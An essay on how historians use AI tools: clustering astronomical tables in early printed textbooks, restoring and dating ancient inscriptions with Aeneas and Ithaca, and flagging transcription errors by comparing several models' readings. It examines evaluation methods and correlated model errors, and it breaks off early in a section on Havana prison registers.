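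The last step did require an expert's labels. A specialist identified pages with the Sun-Zodiac table, which gives the Sun's position in the zodiac for each day of the year. The team took 71 of these pages, from one- and two-page versions of the table, and used half as labelled examples. They then gave each remaining page the label of its nearest match. The resulting groups were 90 per cent pure, meaning that about nine in ten pages were in the correct group. Purity was 78 per cent when the team counted single digits instead of pairs, and 64 per cent with VGG-16, a standard image network that other researchers had trained to recognise objects in photographs.

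The table is a hard test because it contains only the numbers 1 to 31, which gives the software fewer differences to work with. But since all 71 pages came from the same family of tables, the test doesn't measure how many such pages the method would miss among thousands of others.

Although the project used few labels, two senior historians, two postdoctoral researchers and three student assistants spent several years preparing the collection, including the records of who printed each edition, where and when. The team could have grouped the tables without those records, but needed them to trace how the tables spread.

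### What makes two pages look alike

Two pages can get a high similarity score for a bad reason, such as having the same kind of border. To rule this out, the team used BiLRP, an extension of layer-wise relevance propagation. It works backwards from the similarity score through the network, layer by layer, dividing the score among pairs of features, one from each page. A pair gets a large share only if both features are present and the network responds strongly to both. The historian sees the result as lines between the two page images. In the example above, three lines would join the 12s on page A to the 12 on page B, and two would join the 30s, with each line accounting for one of the five points.

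The team tried this on two pages with similar tables. With their own method, the lines joined matching numbers. VGG-16 rated the pages about as similar, but mainly because of table borders and other geometric shapes. The scores alone would have given no reason to prefer one model to the other.

One pair of pages can expose a bad model, but it can't establish that a model that looks good on it will work on the other 48 million pairs. Eberle and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that they could verify their approach from this single pair, without expert labels. The test with 71 pages is stronger evidence, and the lines help explain why VGG-16 did so badly on it.

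The highlighting can also reveal a difference that the score doesn't reflect. The Sun-Zodiac table comes in two versions. The one for the sixteenth century puts the Sun 21 degrees into Capricorn on 1 January, while the one for the time of the ancient poets puts it at 16 degrees. Both contain the same numbers, but one column is shifted against the other. The software treats them as the same table because it ignores position. When the team highlighted the matching 30s, the shift was easy to see. Explaining it required the historical knowledge that lecturers in Wittenberg, a centre of the Protestant Reformation, had introduced the ancient version so that students could date events in classical texts without a difficult conversion.

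Members of the project made a broader case for explanations in their work on the textbooks' illustrations. They first trained a network to tell pictures of mathematical instruments from pages without illustrations. It succeeded, but the pixels highlighted in the explanations showed that it had only learned to detect whether a page had a picture. The team then added machines and scientific diagrams as separate categories. The new network was 96 per cent accurate, and for instruments the highlights fell mostly on finely marked scales, which helped explain some of its mistakes. It mistook a diagram of sunrise times for an instrument because the diagram included a ring with a scale, and it mistook a Jacob's staff, a device for measuring distances, for a machine because the drawing had no scale.

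On this view, an explanation lets historians question a result and find faults that an accuracy figure does not show. The explanation must be faithful to the model, which researchers can test by deleting the highlighted features and checking whether the prediction changes sharply. An explanation written by a language model is harder to rely on because it may sound plausible without reflecting how the model reached its answer. Even a faithful explanation may not help its reader, and Eberle and colleagues did not measure whether historians caught more false matches with the highlighting than without it.

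### How seven climate zones became 24

The main historical finding is that astronomy textbooks across Europe increasingly taught the same mathematics, and that this knowledge spread faster in the late sixteenth century. Eberle and colleagues attribute the acceleration mainly to competition between the French Royal Chair of Mathematics and the Jesuits' Collegio Romano in Rome.

Climate zones show how new material could enter this shared curriculum. Ancient geographers had divided what they considered the habitable world into seven strips, according to the length of the longest day. By the sixteenth century, explorers had shown that the habitable world was much larger, and some textbooks printed tables with 24 zones, from the equator to the polar circle. The team found 117 tables with seven zones, 81 with about 24, and 26 with nine. The nine-zone version reached just far enough north to include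 Wittenberg.

The new 24-zone table was most common at a time when many editions printed it alongside the traditional seven-zone table. The team concludes that the new table succeeded largely because it was connected to an accepted authority.

An expert amended the software's list of climate tables before the team used it, and historians examined the editions behind the patterns. They also knew of material that the software could not have found. Some libraries had scanned books without unfolding their large tables. Other books were missing folded sheets torn out long before scanning, and some authors gave the Sun's positions in ordinary sentences. BiLRP cannot reveal these omissions because it only explains matches between pages that the software has. Historians had to look for the missing Sun-Zodiac material by reading the treatises themselves.

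They also traced a puzzling statistic back to the books. The team measured the variety of tables in print with a formula called entropy:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

Each p is the share of tables that belong to one cluster. Entropy is zero if every page shows the same table, and it rises as the pages spread more evenly over more clusters. For tables dense with numbers, entropy fell sharply in the early 1550s. Most of the fall came from five editions of one work by Finé, and it disappeared when the team removed them. Publishers of the time often put a new title page on unsold sheets and issued them as a new edition, so much of the change reflected how they sold books rather than a sudden agreement among astronomers on the same mathematics.

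The team repeated the calculation with different settings. The fall appeared when they sorted the tables into 500 or more clusters but not with 100, which grouped tables that were too different. It also disappeared when they used a wide time window.

### Knowing why the tables match

A historian can understand why the model matched two tables and still be wrong about the history behind the match. Wittenberg and Frankfurt both had unusually low entropy for the number of tables they printed. In Frankfurt, 13 of the 17 editions were reprints of two editions. The team suspects that Wittenberg's entropy was low because Protestant reformers controlled what the university taught. BiLRP could show that the model matched the tables in each city because of their numbers, but not whether the tables were alike because a publisher reprinted them or because reformers controlled the teaching.

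Eberle and colleagues don't expect it to. They say that explanations help establish whether a model has used relevant features, and that historians must then test any resulting hypothesis by their usual methods. They also treat their two-dimensional maps of the tables as a guide to where to look, not as evidence in themselves.

This works well for Frankfurt, because anyone can count the reprints in the catalogue, but it is harder to apply to claims about motives. In the Max Planck Institute of Geoanthropology's *Using AI to Trace the Evolution of Science*, Jochen Büttner, one of the paper's authors, sees the effort to date ancient events by astronomy as a sign that Europeans preferred mathematical precision to subjective interpretation. The tables show that textbooks gave students a way to calculate those dates, but historians need prefaces, letters and lecture notes to find out why people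 wanted to calculate them. The team also suggests that shared astronomy helped create a European scientific identity. The earlier version of the paper rightly calls this a working hypothesis, since two cities could print identical tables without their readers feeling they had anything else in common.

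## Aeneas: giving historians comparable inscriptions as well as predictions

Aeneas, a system for studying Latin inscriptions, predicts an inscription's missing letters, its date and the Roman province it came from. It also lists other ancient texts that resemble the inscription. Google DeepMind and the University of Nottingham developed it with historians from several universities and released it in July 2025. The list is closer to ordinary historical evidence than the highlighted digits that helped historians see why the Sphaera project's software had matched two pages. Specialists already argue from similar texts, so they know how to judge such a list. But the model that makes the predictions also chooses the texts that seem to support them.

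### How specialists use parallels

Epigraphers, the historians who study inscriptions, have to work out a damaged text's wording, date and place of origin. The object itself often gives little help, because radiocarbon dating doesn't work on stone or metal and many inscriptions are now far from their original sites.

Epigraphers therefore look for parallels, which are texts with similar wording, grammar, set phrases or origins. Suppose a tombstone breaks off after "he lived". If dozens of tombstones from the same town continue with "for" and a number of years, an epigrapher can restore the phrase with some confidence. The parallels can't supply the number itself, because it depends on how long that particular man lived.

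Specialists find parallels through memory and keyword searches. Assael, Sommerschield and colleagues (2022) point out in *Restoring and attributing ancient texts using deep neural networks* that small differences in a search can hide relevant texts. For example, a search for *vixit annis* ("lived for … years") misses stones that have *vixit annos*, which means the same thing.

### From Ithaca to Aeneas

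Ithaca, the predecessor of Aeneas, works on Greek inscriptions. Its developers trained it on 78,608 of them by repeatedly hiding some of the letters and having the model predict them. To fill a gap, Ithaca starts with the letter it can predict with the highest probability, adds it to the text, and then chooses the next. It does this for many restorations at once and lists the 20 most probable. In one Athenian decree with six missing letters, the first suggestion correctly completed the Greek word for "alliance". Lower-ranked suggestions included "assembly", which is wrong but also common in such decrees, so a restoration can fit its context and still be false.

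In the 2022 tests, which hid between one and ten letters of undamaged text, Ithaca's first suggestion was right 62 per cent of the time, and its list of 20 included the right answer 78 per cent of the time. Two graduate students restored 25 per cent of their texts correctly without Ithaca and 72 per cent with its list. They had only a sample of the test texts, but the result suggests that they did more than copy the first suggestion. Ithaca also identified the right region 71 per cent of the time. Its dates were an average of 29 years from historians' proposed ranges, but half were within three years, so a minority of large errors accounts for most of that average.

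For Aeneas, the team combined three databases into a collection of about 176,000 Latin inscriptions. Google DeepMind's *Aeneas transforms how historians connect the past* (2025) explains that a neural network first processes the text, and separate parts of the model then predict the missing letters, the date and the province. The network also turns each inscription into an "embedding", a list of numbers that captures its wording and language, its date and place of origin, and its links to other inscriptions. Aeneas finds parallels by searching for the inscriptions with the most similar embeddings and ranking them by relevance.

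For gaps of up to ten letters, Aeneas's first 20 suggestions include the correct restoration 73 per cent of the time. This falls to 58 per cent when the length of the gap is unknown. Aeneas picks the right province, out of 62, in 72 per cent of cases, and its dates fall within about 13 years of historians' ranges.

Aeneas can use a photograph to help identify the province, but only 5 per cent of the training inscriptions came with one. It restores and dates texts from the transcription alone, so if a historian misreads a worn letter and types the wrong one, Aeneas will base its restoration and parallels on the mistake.

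### Twenty-three historians and 60 inscriptions

The team then tested whether Aeneas helped people who regularly work with inscriptions. Twenty-three of them restored and dated texts from a set of 60 reserved for testing, and worked out where the texts came from. Trevor Evans, a historian at Macquarie University who had no part in the project, writes in *AI for the ancient world* (2025) that they ranged from master's students to professors and worked under a time limit. The participants first did the tasks unaided, then with either Aeneas's parallels alone or both its parallels and its predictions.

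Historians working alone got 39 per cent of the missing characters wrong, according to ZME Science. With Aeneas's predictions they got 21 per cent wrong, which was also better than Aeneas alone. Evans reports that historians with Aeneas also beat both unaided historians and the model at identifying where an inscription came from. In dating, however, Aeneas alone was slightly more accurate than historians using it. The Debrief's *Meet Aeneas, the AI Archaeologist* gives an average error of 31 years for historians alone, 14 for historians with Aeneas and 13 for Aeneas alone.

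If the historians had copied Aeneas's first suggestion every time, they would have matched its score exactly. They did better on restoration and province, so they must have corrected at least some of its mistakes. On dates, there is no sign that their judgment helped, and accepting Aeneas's answer would have been no less accurate on average. The one-year gap is too small to conclude that they made its dates worse.

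These results probably overstate the benefit to an epigrapher with a month and a good library. The time limit held back the unaided historians, and because they always worked without help first, some of the later improvement may have come from a second look at the text. The 21 per cent also does not measure the effect of the parallels alone, since Google DeepMind says the historians did best when they had both the parallels and the predictions.

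### Confidence and accuracy

Evans also reports that the historians found the parallels a useful starting point in 90 per cent of cases, and that Aeneas raised their confidence by 44 per cent. One participant told the team that the parallels had "completely changed my perception of the inscription".

These figures describe what the historians thought of Aeneas and of their own answers. A parallel can be a good place to start reading and still lead to a wrong restoration. The 44 per cent rise in confidence and the fall of about 46 per cent in restoration errors (from 39 to 21) measure different things, so their similar size does not show that the historians' trust rose in line with their accuracy. An average rise in confidence also does not show which answers the historians became more confident in.

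Suppose a historian restores ten inscriptions and rates her confidence in each at 5 out of 10. After using Aeneas, she gets eight of them right and rates all ten at 7.2, a rise of 44 per cent. She is now more accurate, but she can't use her ratings to find the two mistakes. If her trust had followed the quality of each restoration, she might have rated the eight correct ones 8 and the two wrong ones 4. The average would still have been 7.2, but she would have known which two to check again.

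The list of parallels may also raise confidence regardless of what it contains. The Lighthouse team cited earlier work in which even random citations made people trust a chatbot more. Researchers could test this by giving some historians the parallels for a different inscription and checking whether their confidence still rises.

### Two dates for the deeds of Augustus

Historians can better judge how far to trust a prediction if it shows how uncertain it is. The best-known example from Aeneas is the *Res Gestae Divi Augusti*, an inscription in which the emperor Augustus listed his achievements. Historians have long disagreed about when he wrote it. The ancient historian Alison Cooley, who tested Aeneas on the text and co-wrote the Aeneas paper, warns in the University of Warwick's *AI meets antiquity* that the inscription is full of exaggerations, irrelevant dates and misleading references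 to places.

Aeneas spreads its prediction over many possible dates instead of choosing one year. Ithaca had already done this by dividing the period from 800 BCE to 800 CE into decades and giving each a probability. During training, a historian's estimate of 300–250 BCE became five decades with 20 per cent each. For the *Res Gestae*, Aeneas produced a small peak at 10–1 BCE and a larger one at 10–20 CE, around the time of Augustus's death in 14 CE. These peaks match the two main scholarly positions on the date. The clues included spelling, official titles and the names of monuments, and the years mentioned in the text did not distort the prediction.

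A single date would have hidden the two peaks. Suppose the early peak, centred on 5 BCE, had 30 per cent of the probability and the later peak, centred on 15 CE, had 70 per cent. The average would be about 9 CE, which falls outside both peaks. Assael and colleagues used this kind of average to score Ithaca's dates, so a good score is little evidence that the shape of a prediction is reliable.

In Science News' *AI reveals new details about a famous Latin inscription*, Thea Sommerschield, who co-led the work on Aeneas, says that the match with the scholarly debate validates using Aeneas for such tasks. One famous text is weak evidence for this. Reproducing historians' disagreement doesn't show which of them is right, and Aeneas was trained on historians' dates. A better test would take many inscriptions whose dates became certain after Aeneas had dated them, and check whether the periods it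 gave a 70 per cent chance were correct about 70 per cent of the time.

The Ithaca team had carried out a more demanding test on a group of Athenian decrees. Historians traditionally dated them before 446/5 BCE because of the shape of the letter sigma, but recent scholars have moved many of them to the 420s. The team retrained Ithaca without these decrees. The dates in the database were on average 27 years from the newer ones, while Ithaca's predictions were only five years away, so for these decrees the model did more than reproduce the database's dates. It also could not have applied the disputed rule to them, because it works from transcriptions, which don't record the shape of a sigma.

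### What a parallel can prove

A parallel is a real text, so a historian can look it up, read all of it and find out how an editor dated it. This is a clear advantage over the kind of chatbot answer Waddington received, which linked to a neo-Nazi edition described as scholarship. A highlighted word only shows what influenced the model, whereas a phrase's appearance on 20 other altars is evidence of how Romans wrote dedications, however the historian found those altars.

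Aeneas's choice of parallels is less independent of its predictions than the texts themselves are. Suppose a broken stone comes from an altar, but the model's fingerprint for it resembles those of soldiers' tombstones. Aeneas may restore the name of a legion and list ten soldiers' tombstones as parallels. All ten are genuine and seem to support the restoration, but the restoration and the list both depend on the same fingerprint, so their agreement doesn't confirm the restoration. A ranked list of similar texts also leaves out dissimilar ones, so the historian has to search separately to find out how often altars with the same surviving letters continued in some other way.

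People choose parallels selectively too. One participant in the study said that their own search had narrowed to a particular set of inscriptions, while Aeneas's list helped them understand the wider type. In another test, Aeneas matched an altar with a second one from the same region without any information connecting the two. Historians who also search separately can therefore use each set of results to correct the other.

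### When the parallel is an editor's guess

A parallel may also contain words that no longer exist on any stone, because editors restore missing text and print it in square brackets. Epigraphers call the mistake of treating these restorations as established fact "history from square brackets". Assael and colleagues kept such restorations in Ithaca's training texts to have as much text as possible. The databases behind Aeneas also consist of edited inscriptions, so the same concern applies.

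A nineteenth-century editor might have filled gaps on five broken stones with "by decree of the council". A model trained on those texts could then suggest the same phrase for a sixth stone and list the other five as parallels. The historian would seem to have five independent pieces of evidence for the phrase, when all five rest on one editor's opinion.

Assael and colleagues reply that Ithaca offers suggestions for scholars to assess, not certainties, and that the editors' conjectures are plausible restorations of the kind it is meant to produce. This is a reasonable defence of each suggestion on its own, but it is less convincing for the ranking, because a conjecture that editors have often repeated can rank higher without any new evidence from a stone. Historians can guard against this by checking whether the crucial words in a parallel fall inside the editors' brackets.

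Historians can tell an editor's restoration from surviving text only if the transcription keeps the brackets that mark it. *Towards an Armenian Epigraphic Corpus* (Vidal-Gorène, Avetisyan and colleagues, 2026) describes turning ten printed volumes of Armenian inscriptions into a searchable collection. In the first 39 records that specialists checked, the software had an error rate of 2.5 per cent for Armenian letters. But it got 101 of the 134 signs that mark a restoration wrong, including 52 that it mistook for a different kind of bracket and 39 that it left out. The specialists chose these records themselves, so the rates may not hold for the whole collection. Still, the errors show how a readable transcription can make an editor's guess look like surviving text. The project lets specialists correct each record beside a scan of the printed page, and its partners plan to train a model on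 the collection to propose readings for lost passages.

Conjectures also make restoration models hard to test. In *Apollo Restore*, McGovern, Dolganov and colleagues (2026) tested Ithaca on real gaps in Greek inscriptions that editors had already filled. Ithaca's first suggestion matched the editor's reading in 19 per cent of cases, and its first 20 suggestions included that reading in 42 per cent. These rates are much lower than the 2022 figures, but they come from a different collection, and some of the editors may have been wrong.

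The same team had specialists compare readings by its model, Apollo Restore, with editors' restorations, without telling them which was which. In the inscriptions where the two disagreed, the specialists preferred the editor's reading 56 per cent of the time and the model's 20 per cent, and judged them equal in 17 per cent. Editors' conjectures are therefore a useful but fallible standard for judging a model's restorations.

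McGovern and colleagues also argue that earlier tests made the older models look better than they were because most of the gaps tested were short. This isn't quite fair to the 2022 paper, which gave equal weight to every gap length from one to ten letters. But that paper didn't test longer gaps, and the new tests found that the older models' accuracy fell towards zero once gaps passed a length somewhere between eight and 14 letters. The team did not test Aeneas.

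### Specialists' doubts and later use

Evans thinks restoration is the most exciting thing Aeneas does and probably the least useful for research. Like a human scholar's speculative restoration, it can lead careless readers to unsafe conclusions. He sees more value in the parallels, which could help epigraphers work beyond the regions and periods they know best, as long as they check the results against standard references and, where possible, images or the original objects. They would also find mistakes hardest to notice in those less familiar regions and periods. Aeneas works better for some regions and periods than others, and does best around the period with the most inscriptions and the most accurate dates.

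Jason Colavito, an independent researcher, tested Aeneas on a complete first-century inscription from Germany after removing about a third of the text. He told The Debrief that Aeneas identified the style and approximate date and restored common words correctly, but the names and numbers it proposed were far from correct. One trial can't give an error rate, but the pattern makes sense because common phrases recur on thousands of stones, while a name may survive on only one. Yet a historian studying a family or a career needs the names most.

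Colavito also complained that users had to type in the surviving text and estimate how many letters were missing. The developers have since made the system easier to use with a tool, announced in July 2026, that connects Aeneas and Ithaca to Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model (Durham University, 2026). Historians can use it to ask for restorations, dates and maps in ordinary language. *Conversing with antiquity* (Sommerschield, Tsangalidou and Assael) demonstrates the tool on a curse tablet from Bath, an altar from Mainz and a large group of visitors' questions to the oracle at Dodona in Greece.

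For the tablet, in which a woman called Basilia curses whoever stole her silver ring, the tool gave a date and place within historians' ranges. It also wrote an explanation that the team compares to a specialist's commentary. The explanation is convenient, but it means the historian sees the parallels through a language model's account, with the usual risk that the account doesn't match how Aeneas reached its prediction. The three demonstrations come from the tool's developers, who chose the texts. The team could test whether the commentary helps other epigraphers catch mistakes by repeating the 2025 study with some wrong predictions mixed in and giving only half the participants the commentary.

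## Comparing three models' transcriptions to find the words that need checking

Aeneas repeats any mistakes in the transcription a historian gives it. An epigrapher can check a short inscription letter by letter, but a historian with 5,000 pages of correspondence has to decide which words to check. In *When Models Disagree...Transcription Accuracy Improves Significantly* (June 2026), the historian Mark Humphries proposes having one model transcribe the documents and two others read the same images, so that a person checks only the words on which the models differ.

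### How error rates count mistakes

The character error rate has a counterpart for whole words. Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, give the standard formula for the word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the model replaced, D is the number it left out, I is the number it added, and N is the number of words in the correct text. The character error rate applies the same formula to characters. Suppose a fur trader wrote "shot two Mooss" and a model transcribed it as "shot two Moose". One word in three is wrong, so the word error rate is 33 per cent. The character error rate is 7 per cent, because the model got one of the 14 characters wrong (counting spaces).

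Both rates depend on what researchers count as a mistake. In *Gemini 3 Solves Handwriting Recognition and it's a Bitter Lesson* (2025), Humphries and Lianne Leddy tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 50 handwritten English documents from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, including letters, minutes, journals and legal papers. The model got 4.42 per cent of words wrong when they counted every difference, but 1.33 per cent when they ignored differences in capitalisation and punctuation, which are often ambiguous in old handwriting.

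Neither the character error rate nor the word error rate shows how much a mistake matters. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026) tests 17 systems on 175 pages from the archives of Uruguay's military dictatorship. Vision-language models, which take an image and a written instruction together, had the lowest typical error rates. The best had a median character error rate of 1.72 per cent. Yet some of these models replaced one person's name with another's, or extended a list with names that were not on the page. People use this archive to investigate human rights abuses, so an invented name could do serious harm.

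### One transcription, two checkers

Humphries started with a Gemini 3 Pro transcription of 10,060 words, which contained 139 errors, not counting errors in capitalization or punctuation. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 then transcribed the same images, and software flagged every place where either differed from the first transcription. If two models read a word differently, at least one must be wrong. The reviewer sees the flagged word highlighted in both the text and the image, and Humphries says checking it takes a few seconds.

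The models differed at 374 points, which contained 106 of the 139 errors, or 76 per cent. About 28 per cent of these points were errors, compared with 1.4 per cent of all words. Someone checking words at random would have to check nearly 7,700 to find 106 errors. The other 33 errors were among some 9,700 words on which the models agreed, or about one in 290.

Humphries also gave readers figures for other combinations of checkers:

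| Models checking Gemini 3 Pro | Points flagged | Errors caught, out of 139 | Share of flags that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 211 | 74 (53%) | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | about 280 | 89 (64%) | 32% |
| Both | 374 | 106 (76%) | 28% |
| Both, plus OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | about 800 | about 121 (87%) | about 15% |

Adding GPT-5.5 caught 15 more errors, but only about one in 30 of the extra flags marked an actual error. Humphries thought this wasn't worth the effort, given how minor the remaining errors were.

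Correcting all 106 errors brings the word error rate down to 0.33 per cent. But that assumes the reviewer always chooses correctly, and Humphries does not report a separate test of reviewers. *Double Triangle Annotation* (Yi, 2026) describes a similar method for French medical directories, and its reviewers made mistakes. Two pairs of models read each page, one person settled the differences within each pair, and a final reviewer settled what remained. On a test page with about 380 names, addresses and other details, one person accidentally left a whole entry blank, and the final reviewer approved a disputed surname, "Douvillé", without its accent.

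### Why a second model shouldn't make the corrections

Humphries's team used to give a second model the transcription and the images and ask it for corrections. This worked well with models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, because the second model caught obvious mistakes and left most of the text unchanged. With newer models, the second model tends to introduce as many errors as it removes, so the error rate barely changes or rises.

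Suppose the second model fixes half the errors in a text but gets 1 per cent of the correct words wrong. If it starts with 1,000 words containing 200 errors, it fixes 100 and adds 8, leaving 108. If the 1,000 words contain only 14 errors, it fixes 7 and adds about 10, leaving 17, more than it started with.

Humphries's comparison avoids this because a difference between models doesn't change the text until a person has looked at the page. The 268 false alarms take some of the reviewer's time, but they don't add errors.

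### Thirty-three errors without a flag

The remaining 33 errors were words that all three models got wrong in the same way. About a third were corrected or modernised spellings, such as "Moose" where the writer had put "Mooss". Another third were mostly page numbers and words on damaged parts of the page, where the problem was often how to record an illegible word ("pow[er]", "pow" or "[illegible]"). The rest included three misread dates or numbers, two small insertions and five deletions.

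Humphries found no invented passages and says that none of the errors would change the meaning of a text. The second claim is hard to accept for the three errors in dates and numbers without seeing them, since a wrong digit can change the meaning without looking odd.

Three models would almost never miss the same word if their mistakes were independent, meaning that one model's mistake made the others no more likely to err on that word. If each got 1.4 per cent of words wrong, the expected number of words that all three got wrong would be:

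10,060 × 0.014 × 0.014 × 0.014 ≈ 0.03

A historian would need about 36 collections of this size to expect one such word, and the models might still misread it in different ways, which would flag it for checking. The two checkers were less accurate than Gemini 3 Pro, but this doesn't explain the gap. Even if each had independently misread 5 per cent of words, both would have been wrong on an average of only about 0.35 of the 139 words that Gemini 3 Pro misread (139 × 0.05 × 0.05).

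The models' errors were therefore strongly correlated, partly because some words are hard for any model to read. If 100 words are so damaged that each model has a 50% chance of misreading each one, all three models will misread about 12 of them, even if their errors are otherwise independent.

The models also share a bias towards probable text, because they were trained on huge amounts of writing in which "Moose" is far more common than "Mooss". In Humphries and Leddy's earlier test, 61 per cent of Gemini's errors were cases where it replaced what was on the page with something more probable. Gemini usually kept historical spellings, so the problem mainly affects unusual spellings.

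*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) offers a way to think about when models will agree on a wrong reading. If all three models misread a word, and each has a probability s of choosing the same plausible misreading, the probability that they all choose it is s × s × s. A smudged surname might have dozens of plausible misreadings, so s is small and the models will probably disagree. "Mooss" has one obvious misreading, so s could be close to 1.

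In Liu's tests, the models on a panel never all agreed on a wrong answer to any of 60 problems from an American mathematics competition. They did so on 3 per cent of a set of graduate-level science questions, and on 14 per cent of the questions in a broader test with up to ten answers to choose from. Agreement is therefore much better evidence that an answer is correct for some kinds of question than for others.

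Tests on Uruguayan documents suggest that comparing transcriptions should catch some invented text. When Gardella and colleagues gave several models an unreadable patch of a page, most produced plausible words, even when told to mark illegible text. But different models produced different words, so a comparison would have flagged them. This method protects historians better against text that models invent than against corrections they make without marking them.

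### How often models make the same mistake

Research on other tasks suggests that shared mistakes are common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance, since each question had three wrong answers. Wrong answers matched more often between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

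Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same tendency in recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The models had to decide which of two responses was better, and each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time. But they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they err on exactly the same items. The team converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

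n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4

By this measure, three models that agree provide little more evidence than one.

Choosing models from different companies may not help much. In the same study, leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as models from one company. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports that a Gemma model and a Qwen model made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. Humphries's figures are a little more encouraging, since Claude caught more of Gemini 3 Pro's errors than another Gemini model did. But Claude also raised more flags, and we can't tell from one pair of checkers whether the company made the difference.

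These studies show that Humphries's 33 shared errors are not unusual. None of them tested transcription, though, so their percentages don't apply directly to handwriting.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives a reason to send disagreements to a person instead of letting the models vote. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. Yet at least one of the 15 had the correct answer to 98.4 per cent of them. Many of these correct answers were outvoted because the other models shared a mistake. In transcription, a reviewer who sees a lone dissenting reading beside the image has a chance to recover a correct reading that a vote would discard.

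### Finding a checker with different habits

It would be cheaper to ask one model several times. *Where the Readings Disagree* (Mattingly 2026) presents a small program that has one model read each manuscript page five times and colours the places where the readings differ. This can reveal words the model reads inconsistently, but not a mistake it makes every time. On 30 of the competition problems, Liu found that the most common of one model's twelve answers was right 37 per cent of the time, while a panel of different models picked the right answer from the same twelve 57 per cent of the time.

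A less sophisticated model might be better for checking old spellings. In *Error Patterns in Historical OCR*, Vesalainen, Mäkelä and colleagues (2026) compared two systems on eighteenth-century English print. Qwen, a general vision-language model, had a lower character error rate than TrOCR, a dedicated text-recognition model (0.6 per cent against 1.05 per cent). But Qwen sometimes changed "Antient" to "Ancient" and "imploy" to "employ". TrOCR kept closer to the shapes on the page, though its mistakes more often spread along the line. If TrOCR has "Antient" where Qwen has "Ancient", comparing the two will flag the word for checking.

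Lee and colleagues scrambled the letters inside some words on clean printed pages and found that models differed widely in how often they restored the original word instead of copying what was printed. Traditional text-recognition software and Gemini 3 Flash never restored it, but olmOCR-2, a specialised vision-language model, did so 59 per cent of the time. Some vision-language models, such as Gemini 3 Flash, can therefore copy faithfully, at least from clear modern print. Historians could run a similar test on a few pages with unusual spellings before choosing which models to compare.

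Checkers that make different errors can also raise more false alarms. Yi first tried traditional software, found its output too noisy to compare, and then used four vision-language models. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models shared few errors with smaller, less accurate ones, but a checker that makes many mistakes will keep interrupting the reviewer. Nobody has yet repeated Humphries's test with a traditional recogniser as one of the checkers, so it is unclear how many of the 33 errors it would catch or how many false alarms it would raise.

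Each checker must also read the original image. Blind double readings, such as those in the project on Havana's prison registers, follow the same principle. *The American Medical Directory Panel* (2026) compares five automated ways to extract doctors' biographies from old directories, but several start from the same machine-read text. If that text contains a wrong digit, all the methods that use it may repeat the error.

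### English documents and commercial models

Humphries's results come from one team and one set of 50 English documents. The team also runs ArchivePearl, a web tool that includes the method and charges users to recover its costs. A test by other historians on other documents would be more convincing, though none of this makes the figures wrong.

A reader who works on Polish manuscripts reported that no other model could match Gemini on Polish handwriting, which left only two Gemini models to compare. The method needs at least two competent models, and historians may have only one for many languages and scripts.

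The same reader worried about relying on commercial products. Google had already shut down the preview version of Gemini 3 Pro that produced the original transcription, so other researchers can't repeat the test exactly. Humphries also found that the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly less accurate at this task than its predecessor. Active History's *The AI-Enabled Boom in Document Transcription* (2026) argues that archives should use open models, which they can run and adapt on their own computers. Gardella and colleagues used only models they could run locally, because the Uruguayan archive contains sensitive personal information.

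Documentary editors need more accuracy than the method offers. After a reviewer corrected the flagged errors, 3.53 per cent of the words still differed from the originals, mostly in capitals and punctuation. *Gemini as Transcriber?* (2026), by an editor of the letters of the American presidents Zachary Taylor and Millard Fillmore, reports that Gemini once read "Vetos" as "Votes", which changed the meaning of a sentence about presidents rejecting bills. That project has at least two people examine each manuscript a total of at least four times. The editor would use AI for a first draft and keep every later check.

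### What agreement between models is worth

When all three models agree on a word, a historian has good reason to check other words first. If the documents resemble Humphries's, about one agreed word in 290 will be wrong, which is accurate enough for searching a large collection or deciding which letters to read closely. But agreement doesn't verify a word, so the historian should still look at the image before quoting a sentence or relying on a date. Someone studying spelling should be especially careful, because the models' shared errors tend to remove unusual spellings.

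Humphries suggests the method could extend to any knowledge work with structured, well-described tasks. But agreement between models is weaker evidence that they are right when the task requires interpretation. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models tried to identify why pupils were struggling in mathematics tutoring sessions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.76 to 0.78 with one another but only 0.52 to 0.60 with the human experts' joint judgment. Three models could likewise agree that a petition was sarcastic because they all misunderstood the conventions of the time.

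A historian can't tell from the number of flags whether to trust the words on which the models agree. If all three models began to modernise more spellings, they would disagree less often, and the transcription would have fewer flags but more errors. The historian has to check a random sample of the unflagged words. Yi did this for 60 details on which the models agreed and found no errors, but that sample is too small to rule out an error rate of nearly 5 per cent. At Humphries's rate of one error in 290 words, a sample of 60 would contain no errors about four times out of five. At that rate, a historian would need to check nearly 900 words to have a 95 per cent chance of finding an error, and would need a new sample after changing the models or moving to a different kind of handwriting.

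## The Havana prison registers: recording where every value came from

When a historian settles a disagreement between two transcriptions, the finished text usually shows only the chosen reading, so later readers can't see that there was a dispute, who settled it or what the other reading was. A project on the registers of Havana's royal prison keeps this information for every value in its database. *The Machine's Silences* (Sanjurjo, 2026) explains how the team does this and why the team worries most about what the model leaves out.

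### Twelve volumes and four researchers

The nineteenth-century registers list thousands of men, women and children, free and enslaved. They give each prisoner's name, age, legal condition and alleged offence, the authority that made the arrest, and what happened afterwards. According to the Endangered Archives Programme's *Havana’s Royal Prison Logbooks (1836-98)*, no other known Caribbean prison records from that period show a changing prison population in such detail. The registers' paper is acidic and brittle, and the ink is eating into it.

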